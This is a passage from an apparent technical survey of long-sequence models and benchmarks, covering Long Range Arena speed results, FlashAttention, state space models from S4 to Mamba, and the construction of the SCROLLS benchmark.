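LRA's rules allow researchers to copy the original scores, so the early figures have stayed in use. *FLARE++* (Puri, Bandreddi and colleagues, 2026) lists local attention's 2020 average of 46.06 next to 57.51 for a rerun of the ordinary transformer, a gap of more than 11 points. When Dao and colleagues tuned both models, the gap was about three points.

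### Speed and memory

Efficient attention also has to save time and memory, and the models differed widely in how much they saved. Tay and colleagues trained the models on film reviews, 32 at a time, using Google's TPU v3 chips. With 4,000-byte inputs, the Performer was 5.7 times as fast as the ordinary transformer, the Linear Transformer 5.6 times and the Linformer 5.5 times. The Linformer needed the least memory, 0.99 gigabytes per device against 9.48 for the transformer. BigBird, which had the best average accuracy, was only 1.1 times as fast, though it cut memory use to 2.88 gigabytes. With 1,000-byte inputs, no model was more than 1.2 times as fast as the transformer, and BigBird and the Reformer were slower.

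Tay and colleagues stressed that these measurements depend heavily on hardware and code. The Sparse Transformer and Longformer rely on special programs written for graphics processors (GPUs), and these programs do not run on TPUs. The LRA versions instead imitate the models' attention patterns with a mask. This is enough to test accuracy but not speed, so neither model has a speed result. The Reformer also needed an unusual implementation because the standard software lacked fast versions of some of its operations.

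Results on GPUs confirm that the figures do not carry over directly. The table below gives speeds relative to the ordinary transformer. The V100 column comes from Chen, who used the same task and input length as Tay and colleagues. The last column is Dao and colleagues' average over five LRA tasks, some with shorter inputs.

| Model | TPU v3, 4,000 bytes | Memory per TPU device | V100 GPU, 4,000 bytes | GPU, five-task average |
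|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.0 | 9.48 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Performer | 5.7 | 1.06 GB | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Linear Transformer | 5.6 | 1.03 GB | – | 2.3 |
| Linformer | 5.5 | 0.99 GB | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Local attention | 5.3 | 1.37 GB | – | 1.7 |
| BigBird | 1.1 | 2.88 GB | – | – |
| Reformer | 0.8 | 2.28 GB | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On the same film reviews, the Performer's speed advantage shrank from 5.7 times to 1.8. The advantage also varied by task, and Chen measured a factor of 4.3 on Retrieval. The Reformer went from slower than the transformer to faster. The GPU figures are still not entirely fair to every method, because Dao and colleagues ran most models with low-precision arithmetic, which is faster, but had to use full precision for the Performer and local attention.

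Dao and colleagues' main contribution was to speed up the ordinary transformer. A standard program writes the whole score matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention divides the matrix into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory on the chip. For each query, it keeps a running maximum and sum of the scores, so it can compute the softmax exactly without storing the full matrix. In a test with 1,024 tokens, arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

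On LRA, this made the ordinary transformer 2.4 times as fast, about the same speedup as the Linformer and the Linear Transformer, with no approximation. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the input, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, so approximate methods become faster on longer inputs. For the attention operation alone, Dao and colleagues saw this begin between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Much of the advantage that efficient transformers had in 2020, particularly in memory, came from comparing them with a wasteful implementation of ordinary attention.

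### Pretraining on long documents

In December 2021, Xiong and colleagues, all at Meta, tested whether LRA scores predict how well an attention method works in practice. They put eight methods into a common code base and first retrained them on the three LRA tasks with text inputs: ListOps, Text and Retrieval. All the models had two layers and trained until they stopped improving. Their average scores ranged only from 59.3 to 61.7 per cent. All eight scored between 37.1 and 37.9 on ListOps, and the widest gap was 4.2 points, on Text. Local attention, last by a wide margin in 2020, was within 0.3 points of the top and needed the least computation.

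Xiong and colleagues then built a much larger model around each method, using the RoBERTa-large architecture, and pretrained it from scratch on news, stories, books and Wikipedia. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens in 4,096-token sequences, and each processed about 100 billion tokens. Each used roughly 16 gigabytes of memory per sequence. Every model trained for the same number of steps, which took up to about two days on 32 GPUs.

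After pretraining, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three tasks with real documents. In TriviaQA, the model receives a trivia question and a document and marks the words that answer the question. The F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct answer. In document retrieval, the model ranks Wikipedia articles by how well they match a question, and it scores higher when the right article is closer to the top. In Hyperpartisan, the model decides whether a news article is extremely one-sided. The Hyperpartisan test set is small, so they averaged four runs.

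| Attention method | LRA text tasks | Pretraining perplexity | TriviaQA (F1) | Document retrieval | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise local | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Long-Short | 61.7 | 3.36 | 71.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Sliding local window | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Sinkhorn | 60.6 | 4.03 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 95.0 |
| Reformer hashing | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 | 83.6 | 92.2 |
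| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| Nyström | 61.7 | 3.79 | 57.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 | 66.8 | 94.9 |

The methods had scored almost the same on LRA, but now they differed widely. The Performer was 0.4 points behind blockwise local attention on the LRA tasks but 41 points behind on TriviaQA. Nyström attention tied for first on LRA but came second to last on TriviaQA. Across the eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.3. Only Long-Short beat blockwise local attention in pretraining. It also uses local attention, combined with a compressed version of the whole input, and it did slightly worse than blockwise local attention on all three document tasks.

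The Performer and the Linformer process text faster than blockwise attention, so comparing them after an equal number of training steps might put them at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues therefore also compared the three after equal training time. Blockwise attention still had the lowest perplexity, at 4.04, against 4.31 for the Linformer and 6.36 for the Performer. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the document tasks with equal training time.

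A difference in setup may explain part of the TriviaQA result. In most models, Xiong and colleagues used the words of the question as global tokens, like those in Longformer. The Linformer, Nyström and Performer models had no global tokens because their attention works differently, and they had the three lowest scores on TriviaQA. But the Linformer was only a few points behind the rest, so the missing global tokens can't easily account for the Performer's much lower score. The Performer was also much worse at predicting hidden tokens during pretraining, which suggests a more general weakness at this scale.

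### How much distance the document tasks require

Local attention did well, so the document tasks may not depend on distant text at all. Xiong and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the blockwise model, which carries information over long distances through global tokens and overlapping blocks. With overlap, each token attends to its own block of 128 tokens and half of each neighbouring block, so information can move further with every layer. When they removed the overlap, they doubled the block size so that each token still attended to the same number of others.

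| Blockwise model | Perplexity | TriviaQA (F1) | Document retrieval | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Without overlap | 3.52 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 96.5 |
| Without overlap or global tokens | 3.54 | 61.0 | 85.4 | 94.6 |

Removing the overlap also had opposite effects on perplexity and task performance, making perplexity worse but slightly improving the results on all three tasks. Xiong and colleagues suspect that overlap mainly helps tokens at the edge of a block, which would otherwise have context on only one side, and does little to help the model use distant text.

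The model in the last row of the table has no overlap or global tokens, so no information can pass between blocks. In document retrieval, it represents an article by the vector of the first token, so it can use only the first 256 tokens, yet it scored slightly higher than the complete model. Xiong and colleagues note that the relevant passage tends to come at the beginning of a Wikipedia article. The Hyperpartisan classifier also relies on the first token, so the same limit should apply, but its accuracy was only 0.4 points below the complete model's. These results give little reason to think that the two tasks test long-range ability, even though their documents are long.

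TriviaQA requires some communication between blocks, since removing the global tokens lowered the score by 12 points. The model without them still scored 61.0, almost twice the Performer's score. If the question comes at the start of the input, as is usual, this model processed every block after the first without access to the question, so many of the answers must be near the beginning of the document or easy to guess.

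Larger blocks also helped, though there was little gain beyond 256 tokens. In the version without overlap, TriviaQA scores rose from 68.9 with 64-token blocks to 70.7 with 128, 73.2 with 256 and 73.5 with 512. The models apparently benefited from a few hundred tokens of detailed local context and a way to compare each passage with the question.

Xiong and colleagues used this finding to simplify Longformer. Like Longformer, their model started from RoBERTa's weights, but it used separate blocks instead of overlapping windows. It scored 77.9 on TriviaQA against Longformer's 77.8 and processed text more than twice as fast during pretraining.

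### What the comparison leaves open

The study shows that a ranking based on LRA's text tasks is a poor guide to choosing an attention method for a pretrained language model, but not which difference between the two settings is responsible. The second set of models was far larger, was pretrained, and used word pieces instead of bytes, and the tasks were different. Any of these changes could have reordered the methods. The study also did not include an ordinary transformer with full attention over 4,096 tokens, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using local attention. At least two of the document tasks can be done well from the opening of a document, so the study had little chance of detecting whether one method was better than another at using distant text.

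Xiong and colleagues also limited the study to encoders, which process the whole input at once, and left models that generate text to future research. Chen's experiments offer some evidence about those models. Chen's Performer and ordinary transformer had nearly equal averages on four LRA tasks, 64.87 and 64.81. But when Chen trained six-layer versions to predict the next token of Wikipedia articles, the Performer's perplexity was 36.87, worse than the transformer's 30.18. *The Devil in Linear Transformer* reports a perplexity above 75 for another six-layer Performer on the same collection of articles, though its LRA average was a respectable 58.00. Chen's models processed only 512 tokens at a time, so the Performer's disadvantage in predicting text appears even on short inputs.

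## State space models and the solution of Path-X

Path-X remained unsolved for about a year. In late 2021, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, which classified 88 per cent of Path-X images correctly. S4 uses no attention. It is a state space model, a sequence model built on a linear recurrence that can also be computed as one long convolution.

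### A recurrence and a convolution

A state space model processes a sequence of numbers u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. It keeps a state x, a list of N numbers that summarises the input so far. At each step it multiplies the old state by a matrix A, adds the new input multiplied by a vector B, and computes an output with a vector C:

xₙ = Axₙ₋₁ + Buₙ

yₙ = Cxₙ

An ordinary recurrent network also applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step. S4 leaves this out, so the steps are easy to write out in full. If the state starts at zero:

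x₀ = Bu₀

x₁ = ABu₀ + Bu₁

x₂ = A²Bu₀ + ABu₁ + Bu₂

The third output is therefore y₂ = CA²Bu₀ + CABu₁ + CBu₂. An input k steps back always has the weight

Kₖ = CAᵏB

wherever in the sequence it occurs. The model thus applies one fixed list of weights, called a kernel, at every position, which is a convolution. The filters of an ordinary image network cover a few neighbouring pixels, while S4's kernel is as long as the input.

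S4 can compute the same output as a convolution, which suits training, or as a recurrence, which suits generation. On Path-X, the recurrence would take 16,384 sequential steps, which is slow in training, while the convolution gives all the outputs in parallel. Computed directly, the convolution needs about 134 million multiplications per kernel. A fast Fourier transform turns it into a multiplication of frequencies and reduces the work to the order of n log n, or a few hundred thousand operations. When S4 generates text or images one element at a time, it uses the recurrence, because each step takes the same amount of computation however long the sequence already is. Gu and colleagues measured about 60 times the generation speed of an ordinary transformer.

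An S4 layer runs a separate recurrence for each feature, then applies a nonlinear function and mixes the features at each position. For Path-X, Gu and colleagues stacked six such layers with 256 features each and averaged the final outputs over all positions to choose a label.

### How long one number can remember

In the simplest case, the state is one number and B and C equal 1, so the weight at lag k is Aᵏ. With A = 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and about 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. An input that far back has practically no effect on the output, so the model can't learn to use it. With A = 0.9999, the weight is still about 0.19 at a lag of 16,384, the full length of Path-X. Values above 1 don't solve the problem, because the weights grow exponentially with lag. With A = 1.001, the weight at a lag of 16,384 is about 13 million.

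S4 treats the input as samples of a continuous signal and derives these multipliers using a step size Δ that it learns for each feature. For a single number with a continuous decay rate a, the multiplier per step is roughly e^(aΔ). A smaller step size gives a longer memory by bringing the multiplier closer to 1. If a is −0.5, a step size of 0.2 gives a multiplier of about 0.9, and a step size of 0.0002 gives 0.9999.

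But a single slowly fading number records little about the input. With A = 0.9999, it is close to a plain sum of the last several thousand inputs, so for an image it would indicate roughly how many white pixels there were but not where they were. S4 instead keeps 64 numbers per feature, and the matrix A determines what they record.

### The HiPPO initialization

S4's starting values for A come from HiPPO, a mathematical theory of memory that Gu and others published in 2020. Babaei, White and Baraniuk (2025), in *W4S4*, describe it as a method for approximating a curve. The curve is the history of the input. HiPPO approximates it with a sum of Legendre polynomials, which are a constant, a straight line, a parabola and increasingly wavy curves. The state holds the coefficients of this sum, and the recurrence updates them as each new input arrives. With rows n and columns k numbered from zero,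 the matrix is:

Aₙₖ = −√(2n+1) √(2k+1) if n > k

Aₙₖ = −(n+1) if n = k

Aₙₖ = 0 if n < k

S4 uses a version whose approximation is most accurate for recent inputs and coarser for older ones. The kernel therefore decays slowly even before training. Training then adjusts the matrix along with the model's other parameters.

HiPPO greatly improved accuracy. In an earlier state space model, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel. Gu and colleagues then compared several starting matrices on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using small models without the usual precautions against overfitting. When they let training adjust A, every version classified the training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points.

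In that experiment, HiPPO therefore helped mainly by biasing the model towards patterns that generalize to new images. The transformers tested in 2020 had overfitted in the same way on LRA's Image task. Gu and colleagues' models differed only in the structure and initial values of one matrix, so a low score on such a task is weak evidence that an architecture can't represent the solution.

HiPPO also made the kernel hard to compute. The obvious method multiplies by A once per position, about 67 million operations for a state of 64 numbers and an input of 16,384. A diagonal matrix would be much cheaper, since raising it to a power only means raising each diagonal entry to that power. The HiPPO matrix does have a diagonal form, but the conversion involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), about 5 × 10²⁵ for N = 64, which ruins the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Gu and colleagues found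 a way around this:

1. They split the HiPPO matrix into a part that converts safely to diagonal form and a simple correction.
2. They compute the kernel's Fourier transform instead of the kernel itself, which replaces the powers of A with a matrix inverse.
3. A standard formula, the Woodbury identity, separates the correction from this inverse. Only sums of simple fractions remain, for which fast algorithms exist.
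4. An inverse Fourier transform then gives the kernel.

The number of operations grows roughly with N plus the sequence length, instead of N² times the length. Compared with the earlier state space model, S4 was up to 30 times as fast and used up to 400 times less memory. On inputs of 4,096 elements, it trained 5.2 times as fast as an ordinary transformer and about as fast as the Linear Transformer.

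### S4's scores and how they changed

The scores in the current version of the S4 paper are higher than those Gu and colleagues first published.

| Task | Transformer (2020) | S4, first version | S4, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 58.35 | 59.60 |
| Text | 64.27 | 76.02 | 86.82 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 87.09 | 90.90 |
| Image | 42.44 | 87.26 | 88.65 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 86.05 | 94.20 |
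| Path-X | Chance | 88.10 | 96.35 |
| Average | 53.66 | 80.48 | 86.09 |

The update added 10.8 points on Text and about 8 each on Pathfinder and Path-X. Parts of the paper's prose still give the old average of 80.48 and the old Path-X score of 88 per cent, so later papers cite both sets. Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to "minor hyperparameter changes" (settings such as the learning rate). In *Mega*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead describe the updated models as larger and better tuned. Their rerun averaged 85.86, so the higher scores are reproducible. The average rose by 5.6 points with no change to the method, several times BigBird's lead over the ordinary transformer in 2020.

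Gu and colleagues took the transformer scores from the original LRA paper but chose S4's size and training length separately for each task. On Retrieval, the first S4 model had six layers instead of the four LRA prescribes, and it trained for up to 20 passes through the data, compared with little more than one for the 2020 models. An ordinary transformer had already gained 22 points on this task in the *Nyströmformer* rerun, so training probably accounts for much of S4's 30-point lead there. Training can't explain the Image result, because Gu and colleagues report that S4 beat every earlier score on that task within one pass through the data.

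Gu and colleagues also inspected the kernels that S4 had learned on Path-X. Many in the first layer covered only a few rows of the image, while those in the last layer spanned all 16,384 positions. They took this as confirmation that S4 learns long-range dependencies. But a model may give weight to distant positions without needing them, which is also the objection to LRA's "required attention span".

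### Two ways to compute an average

The transformer's average is 53.66 in the table above but 54.39 in the original LRA paper because only the first includes Path-X. Tay and colleagues left Path-X out and divided the sum of the other five scores, 271.94, by five. Gu and colleagues counted the failure on Path-X as 50 per cent, the score for guessing, and divided the new sum, 321.94, by six. Including Path-X at 50 lowers averages above 50 and raises those below it, so BigBird falls from 55.01 to 54.17 and local attention rises from 46.06 to 46.71.

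Some tables mix five-task and six-task averages. Ma and colleagues list the transformer's five-task average of 54.39 next to S4's six-task average of 86.09, and *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) does the same. S4 averages 84.03 without Path-X, so its lead over the 2020 transformer is 29.6 points on five tasks and 32.4 on six. Guessing on all six tasks gives an average of 36.67.

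### Which parts of S4 were necessary

Over the next year and a half, researchers removed or replaced most of S4's distinctive parts, and scores hardly fell.

*On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) presents S4D, which drops S4's correction to the diagonal matrix and keeps only the diagonal part. Each number in the state then evolves separately, as in the scalar example, except that the multipliers are complex. One version starts the continuous values at −½ + iπn for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The real part makes each component fade, and the imaginary part makes it oscillate, faster for higher n. The kernel is therefore a sum of fading waves, whose mixture of frequencies preserves information about where an input occurred. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) points out that the behaviour per step also depends strongly on the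 learned step size. S4D averaged 84.89 on LRA, about a point below S4.

The convolution was also unnecessary. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) introduced S5 in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. S5 replaces the separate recurrences for each feature with a single recurrence for the whole vector. It computes this recurrence with a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. On Path-X this takes about 14 rounds instead of 16,384 steps. S5 averaged 87.46 per cent across the Long Range Arena and reached 98.58 per cent on Path-X.

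Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, approached the question from the other end. They placed an ordinary recurrent layer in S4's six-layer architecture and changed it step by step. (Their Image task used colour pictures, which makes those scores hard to compare with others.)

| Recurrence | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image (colour) |
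|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear (ReLU) | 37.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 69.7 |
| Nonlinear (tanh) | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Linear | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |

Even the nonlinear versions, an old design with no special memory, scored about the same as S4 on Text and Retrieval. S4's high scores on these two text tasks are therefore weak evidence about HiPPO or long memory. The results differed on the picture tasks, where none of the three versions beat chance on Pathfinder or Path-X.

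To solve those problems, Orvieto and colleagues used a complex diagonal matrix, parameterised it to keep the state from exploding, chose starting values suited to long memory and normalised the size of the state. The resulting linear recurrent unit matched the state space models on every LRA task without HiPPO or continuous time, which Smith and colleagues had suggested were probably why S4 and S5 outperformed earlier linear recurrent networks. Orvieto and colleagues' results indicate that performance depends on the general spread of decay rates and frequencies at the start of training, not on HiPPO's exact values.

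Li and colleagues removed the recurrence. They argued that S4 works because its kernel has few adjustable parameters relative to its length and weights that decay with distance, and that these two properties are sufficient. On Path-X, a layer with 256 features would need about four million parameters if every kernel weight were learned separately, which would make overfitting more likely.

Their model, SGConv, builds each kernel from pieces that double in length. Every piece has the same number of parameters, which are stretched to the required length by interpolation. With 64 parameters per piece, nine pieces cover 16,384 positions with 576 parameters. Each piece has half the weight of the one before, so the last piece, which covers the more distant half of the input, is scaled by 1/256. This decay is much slower than that of a scalar memory with A = 0.9, so distant inputs still affect the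 output. SGConv averaged 87.17, a point above S4, and scored 97.83 on Path-X. When Li and colleagues removed the decay in a test on film reviews, accuracy dropped.

This is an odd result for a benchmark of long-range ability, because it suggests that models do well on LRA partly by favoring nearby positions.

The results for MEGA, Ma and colleagues' model, point the same way, and MEGA keeps attention. Before each attention operation, it smooths the sequence with an exponential moving average:

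yₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)yₜ₋₁

The moving average is a small state space model with a multiplier between 0 and 1. MEGA uses several such averages per feature, in a slightly more flexible form, and computes the queries and keys from the smoothed sequence. Its average score of 88.21 was higher than that of any state space model discussed here. Without the moving average, accuracy on Text and Image fell sharply.

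Ma and colleagues also limited attention to within chunks of 128 elements (4,096 on Path-X), so that only the moving average could carry information between chunks. The average score was still 85.66. On Text, the model reached about 90 per cent accuracy with chunks of only 16 bytes.

| Task | S4D | MEGA, chunked | S4, updated | SGConv | S5 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 60.47 | 58.76 | 59.60 | 61.45 | 62.15 | 63.14 |
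| Text | 86.18 | 90.19 | 86.82 | 89.20 | 89.31 | 90.43 |
| Retrieval | 89.46 | 90.97 | 90.90 | 91.11 | 91.40 | 91.25 |
| Image | 88.19 | 85.80 | 88.65 | 87.97 | 88.00 | 90.44 |
| Pathfinder | 93.06 | 94.41 | 94.20 | 95.46 | 95.33 | 96.01 |
| Path-X | 91.95 | 93.81 | 96.35 | 97.83 | 98.58 | 97.98 |
| Average | 84.89 | 85.66 | 86.09 | 87.17 | 87.46 | 88.21 |

### Why Mamba does poorly on LRA

S4's lead did not extend to language. When Gu and colleagues trained it to predict Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 20.95, slightly worse than the 20.51 of a transformer of similar size. By contrast, Mamba, a state space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, performs well on language, but *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (Yu and Erichson, 2025) reports that its LRA average is only 66.59. That is above every transformer of 2020 but almost 20 points below S4. Mamba's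 ListOps score of 38.02 is barely better than that of the rule based on the first symbol alone.

Unlike S4, Mamba is selective. Its step size Δ and vectors B and C depend on the current input, so it can keep some inputs and skip others. Yu and Erichson give three reasons why this design causes problems on LRA.

One is limited expressiveness. In S4D, each feature has its own B and C, while Mamba derives them from weights that all features share. Mamba's features therefore behave more alike, which makes the layer effectively narrower. Yu and Erichson proved that a single S4D layer can approximate any continuous function of its input sequence, while a single Mamba layer with a fixed step size can't. Real Mamba models stack many layers and vary the step size, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. When Yu and Erichson made S4D share B and C across features, its accuracy on greyscale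 CIFAR-10 fell from about 88 per cent to below 80.

Another is an unsuitable inductive bias. In the scalar example with a = −0.5, a step size of 0.0002 preserves 99.99 per cent of the state. If one input raises the step size to 10, the state is multiplied by e⁻⁵ and loses more than 99 per cent of its earlier content. This can help with language, where a few words carry most of the meaning, but there is little reason for one pixel's shade of grey to erase the memory of earlier pixels. Yu and Erichson tested this by asking models to report the size of the first number in a sequence, which was followed by zeros and then random values. S4D succeeded in every setting, but Mamba's layer failed when the first number was small and the final values were large.

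The third is unstable training. Yu and Erichson observed that a single training step could reduce an accurate Mamba model to chance accuracy. In their analysis, the ratio of the gradient for Mamba's step-size setting to the gradient for S4D's grows roughly with the square root of the input length. Path-X inputs are sixteen times as long as Pathfinder's, so the ratio would be about four times as large.

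Their modified model, B₂S₆, divides the features into blocks that each make their own selection. It also adds to B a bias, a learned term that differs between features and does not depend on the input. The model uses complex numbers, and the settings that control the step size learn more slowly. Yu and Erichson tested several of these changes on CIFAR-10, with 128 features throughout:

| Number of blocks | All changes | Without the bias | Real instead of complex numbers |
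|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.56 | 71.77 | 47.82 |
| 8 | 87.19 | 81.54 | 53.81 |
| 128 | 85.32 | 84.79 | 56.45 |

Blocks and bias both help, and the bias matters most when there are few blocks, as expected from the argument about width. Using complex numbers makes a far larger difference, over 33 points with eight blocks, but Yu and Erichson do not include it among the three causes they single out. The experiment covers only one task, with inputs of about 1,000 pixels, so it does not show which change was decisive on Path-X.

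| Task | Mamba | S7 | B₂S₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.02 | 63.77 | 63.85 |
| Text | 82.98 | 87.22 | 88.32 |
| Retrieval | 72.14 | 91.80 | 91.44 |
| Image | 69.82 | 61.14 | 88.81 |
| Pathfinder | 69.26 | 65.62 | 95.93 |
| Path-X | 67.32 | 61.50 | 97.90 |
| Average | 66.59 | 71.82 | 87.71 |

B₂S₆ averages 21 points more than Mamba and slightly more than S5, but less than MEGA, which dates from 2022. In a preliminary test, B₂S₆ predicted text about as well as Mamba. S7, another selective model, equals or beats S4 on the three tasks with text or symbols but scores far lower on the three with pixels. This fits the idea that selection suits discrete symbols better than pixels, although B₂S₆ does well on both.

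### What researchers concluded about transformers

Many researchers took these results as evidence that transformers handle long-range dependencies badly. Gu and colleagues attributed the earlier failures on Path-X to limits of memory or computation, or to an inability to learn such long dependencies. Smith and colleagues wrote that efficient transformers still performed poorly on very long tasks. In 2023, Orvieto and colleagues considered LRA an appropriate test of long-range ability because transformers did not do well on most of it while state space models excelled.

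The scores indicate only that ordinary transformers generalize much less well to new inputs than state space models when both are small and trained from scratch on LRA's labelled examples. MEGA has the highest average and uses attention over the whole input, so attention itself is not the obstacle. Ma and colleagues attribute the transformer's weakness to its lack of built-in preferences about position, which forces it to learn every pattern of dependence from the data. If they were right, better training might give a transformer such preferences. Researchers later tested this with self-pretraining, which they also applied to S4. Other experiments used small convolution kernels to examine how much long-range dependence the tasks require.

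## How SCROLLS was assembled from long documents and how its first models did

Models that did well on LRA did not reliably do well on language tasks. In January 2022, Uri Shaham, Elad Segal and colleagues introduced *SCROLLS* ("Standardized CompaRison Over Long Language Sequences"), a benchmark that consists entirely of language tasks. It combines seven existing datasets of long documents, including government reports, meeting transcripts and whole novels.

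### Objections to LRA

Shaham and colleagues considered LRA too limited for language research. Only two of its tasks, the film reviews and the research papers, involve natural language. Much of the length of their inputs comes from splitting text into bytes, and LRA cuts each text off at 4,000 bytes, or fewer than 1,000 words. Models therefore never encounter the dependencies found in naturally long texts. LRA's mixture of pixels, arithmetic and text also makes it unsuitable for pretrained language models.

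The cut-off mainly affects the research papers, since most film reviews fit within it. SCROLLS also lacks LRA's control over training conditions because it allows pretraining. A high score alone therefore does not show whether the result came from a better attention method, a larger model or better pretraining.

Shaham and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the other common tests. Perplexity mostly reflects local patterns, and the usual summarisation datasets test models on generating the abstracts of scientific papers, so they cover only academic writing.

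### The seven datasets

Shaham and colleagues reviewed existing datasets and chose seven by hand. They looked for naturally long texts and gave priority to tasks that require a model to combine information from different parts of a document.

| Dataset | Task | Documents | Mean input (words) | Mean output (words) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Summarise a report | US government reports | 7,886 | 492.5 | 19,402 |
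| SummScreenFD | Summarise an episode | Television transcripts | 5,598 | 99.6 | 4,348 |
| QMSum | Summarise what is relevant to a query | Meeting transcripts | 9,497 | 69.7 | 1,810 |
| Qasper | Answer a question | Research papers | 3,629 | 11.4 | 5,692 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question | Books and film scripts | 51,653 | 4.6 | 71,187 |
| QuALITY | Choose one of four answers | Stories and articles | 4,193 | 10.3 | 6,737 |
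| ContractNLI | Check a statement against a contract | Non-disclosure agreements | 1,706 | 1.4 | 10,319 |

*Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced GovReport, a collection of reports that the US Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress, with summaries written by experts. To locate the important content, Huang and colleagues divided each report into ten equal parts and counted how many of the summary's two-word sequences had appeared by the end of each part. More than 18 per cent first appeared in the second half, compared with about 10 per cent for scientific papers from arXiv. Important content therefore tends to come later in the reports than in the papers, though most of the matching sequences still appear in the first half.

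SummScreenFD comes from *SummScreen* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2021), which pairs transcripts of television episodes with recaps from Wikipedia and the website TVMaze. It includes only episodes for which more than 85 per cent of the characters in the recap also appear in the transcript. The transcripts come from two websites, but Shaham and colleagues used only those from ForeverDreaming, which covers 88 shows, because the other site covers only ten. Television dialogue often implies the plot without stating it, and episodes switch between subplots, so a sentence in a recap may depend on scenes hundreds of lines apart. Much of the transcript is also irrelevant to the recap. An average transcript has about 21 characters, of whom about six appear in the recap.

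Each summary in QMSum has to answer a particular query. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021) took 232 transcripts of meetings about the design of a remote control, weekly research meetings in Berkeley, and committee meetings of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. Annotators marked the topics of each meeting, then wrote queries from a list of standard types, such as a speaker's opinion or the reason for a proposal. The text relevant to a query had to be longer than ten turns of conversation or 200 words, to keep the task from becoming simple question answering. But 200 words is only about 2 per cent of an average transcript, so most of a meeting can be irrelevant to a query.

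People who write questions while looking at a passage tend to ask about that passage alone. The question writers for Qasper and NarrativeQA did not see the full documents, which avoided this problem. For Qasper, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues asked regular readers of natural language processing papers to read a title and abstract and write down what else they wanted to know (*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, 2021). Other readers then answered from the full paper and marked the smallest set of passages that supported each answer. Among answers supported by text alone, 55.5 per cent needed evidence from more than one paragraph. About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the paper, and a model has to mark these as unanswerable.

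For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) gave question writers a Wikipedia summary of a book or film script. They asked the writers to use their own words and to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. A model receives the full story. The original dataset has 46,765 questions on 1,567 stories. SCROLLS has more NarrativeQA examples than that because Shaham and colleagues turned alternative answers to the same question into separate examples for training and validation.

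Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) argue that this method has a drawback, since more than 60 per cent of NarrativeQA's questions ask what or who and less than a tenth ask for a reason. For their own dataset, *QuALITY*, they hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, to read an entire story or article and write ten multiple-choice questions about it. Five other people then tried to answer each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. A further group read the whole text with no time limit. A question counted as hard, and earned its writer a bonus, if most of the hurried readers got it wrong and the unhurried ones got it right. Half of the questions are hard by this definition. The procedure filters out questions that a keyword search can answer, but a question may also be too hard to answer in 45 seconds because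 it requires careful thought about a single paragraph.

ContractNLI is the most uniform of the seven datasets because it pairs every contract with the same 17 statements. Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and wrote statements that a lawyer might want to check, for example that some obligations continue after the agreement ends. Pairing each agreement with each statement gives 607 × 17 = 10,319 examples. The task is to classify the statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. The contracts average 1,706 words, which makes them the shortest documents in SCROLLS.

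### One format for all tasks

Before combining the datasets, Shaham and colleagues cleaned three of them. They removed 64 examples from GovReport, including any report less than twice as long as its summary and any that contained the summary word for word. They also removed 63 Qasper papers with fewer than 8,192 characters, which seemed lower in quality, and stripped licences and web-page code from the NarrativeQA stories.

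*SCROLLS* then turned every example into an input text and an output text. The input is the question, two line breaks and the document. In QuALITY the four options follow the question, in ContractNLI the statement takes the question's place, and in GovReport and SummScreenFD the input is only the document. The output is always text, even when it is a single word such as "Entailment". Any model that generates text can therefore attempt all seven tasks without modification. Researchers still fine-tuned a separate copy of their model for each dataset, a step that *ZeroSCROLLS* (2023) later dropped.

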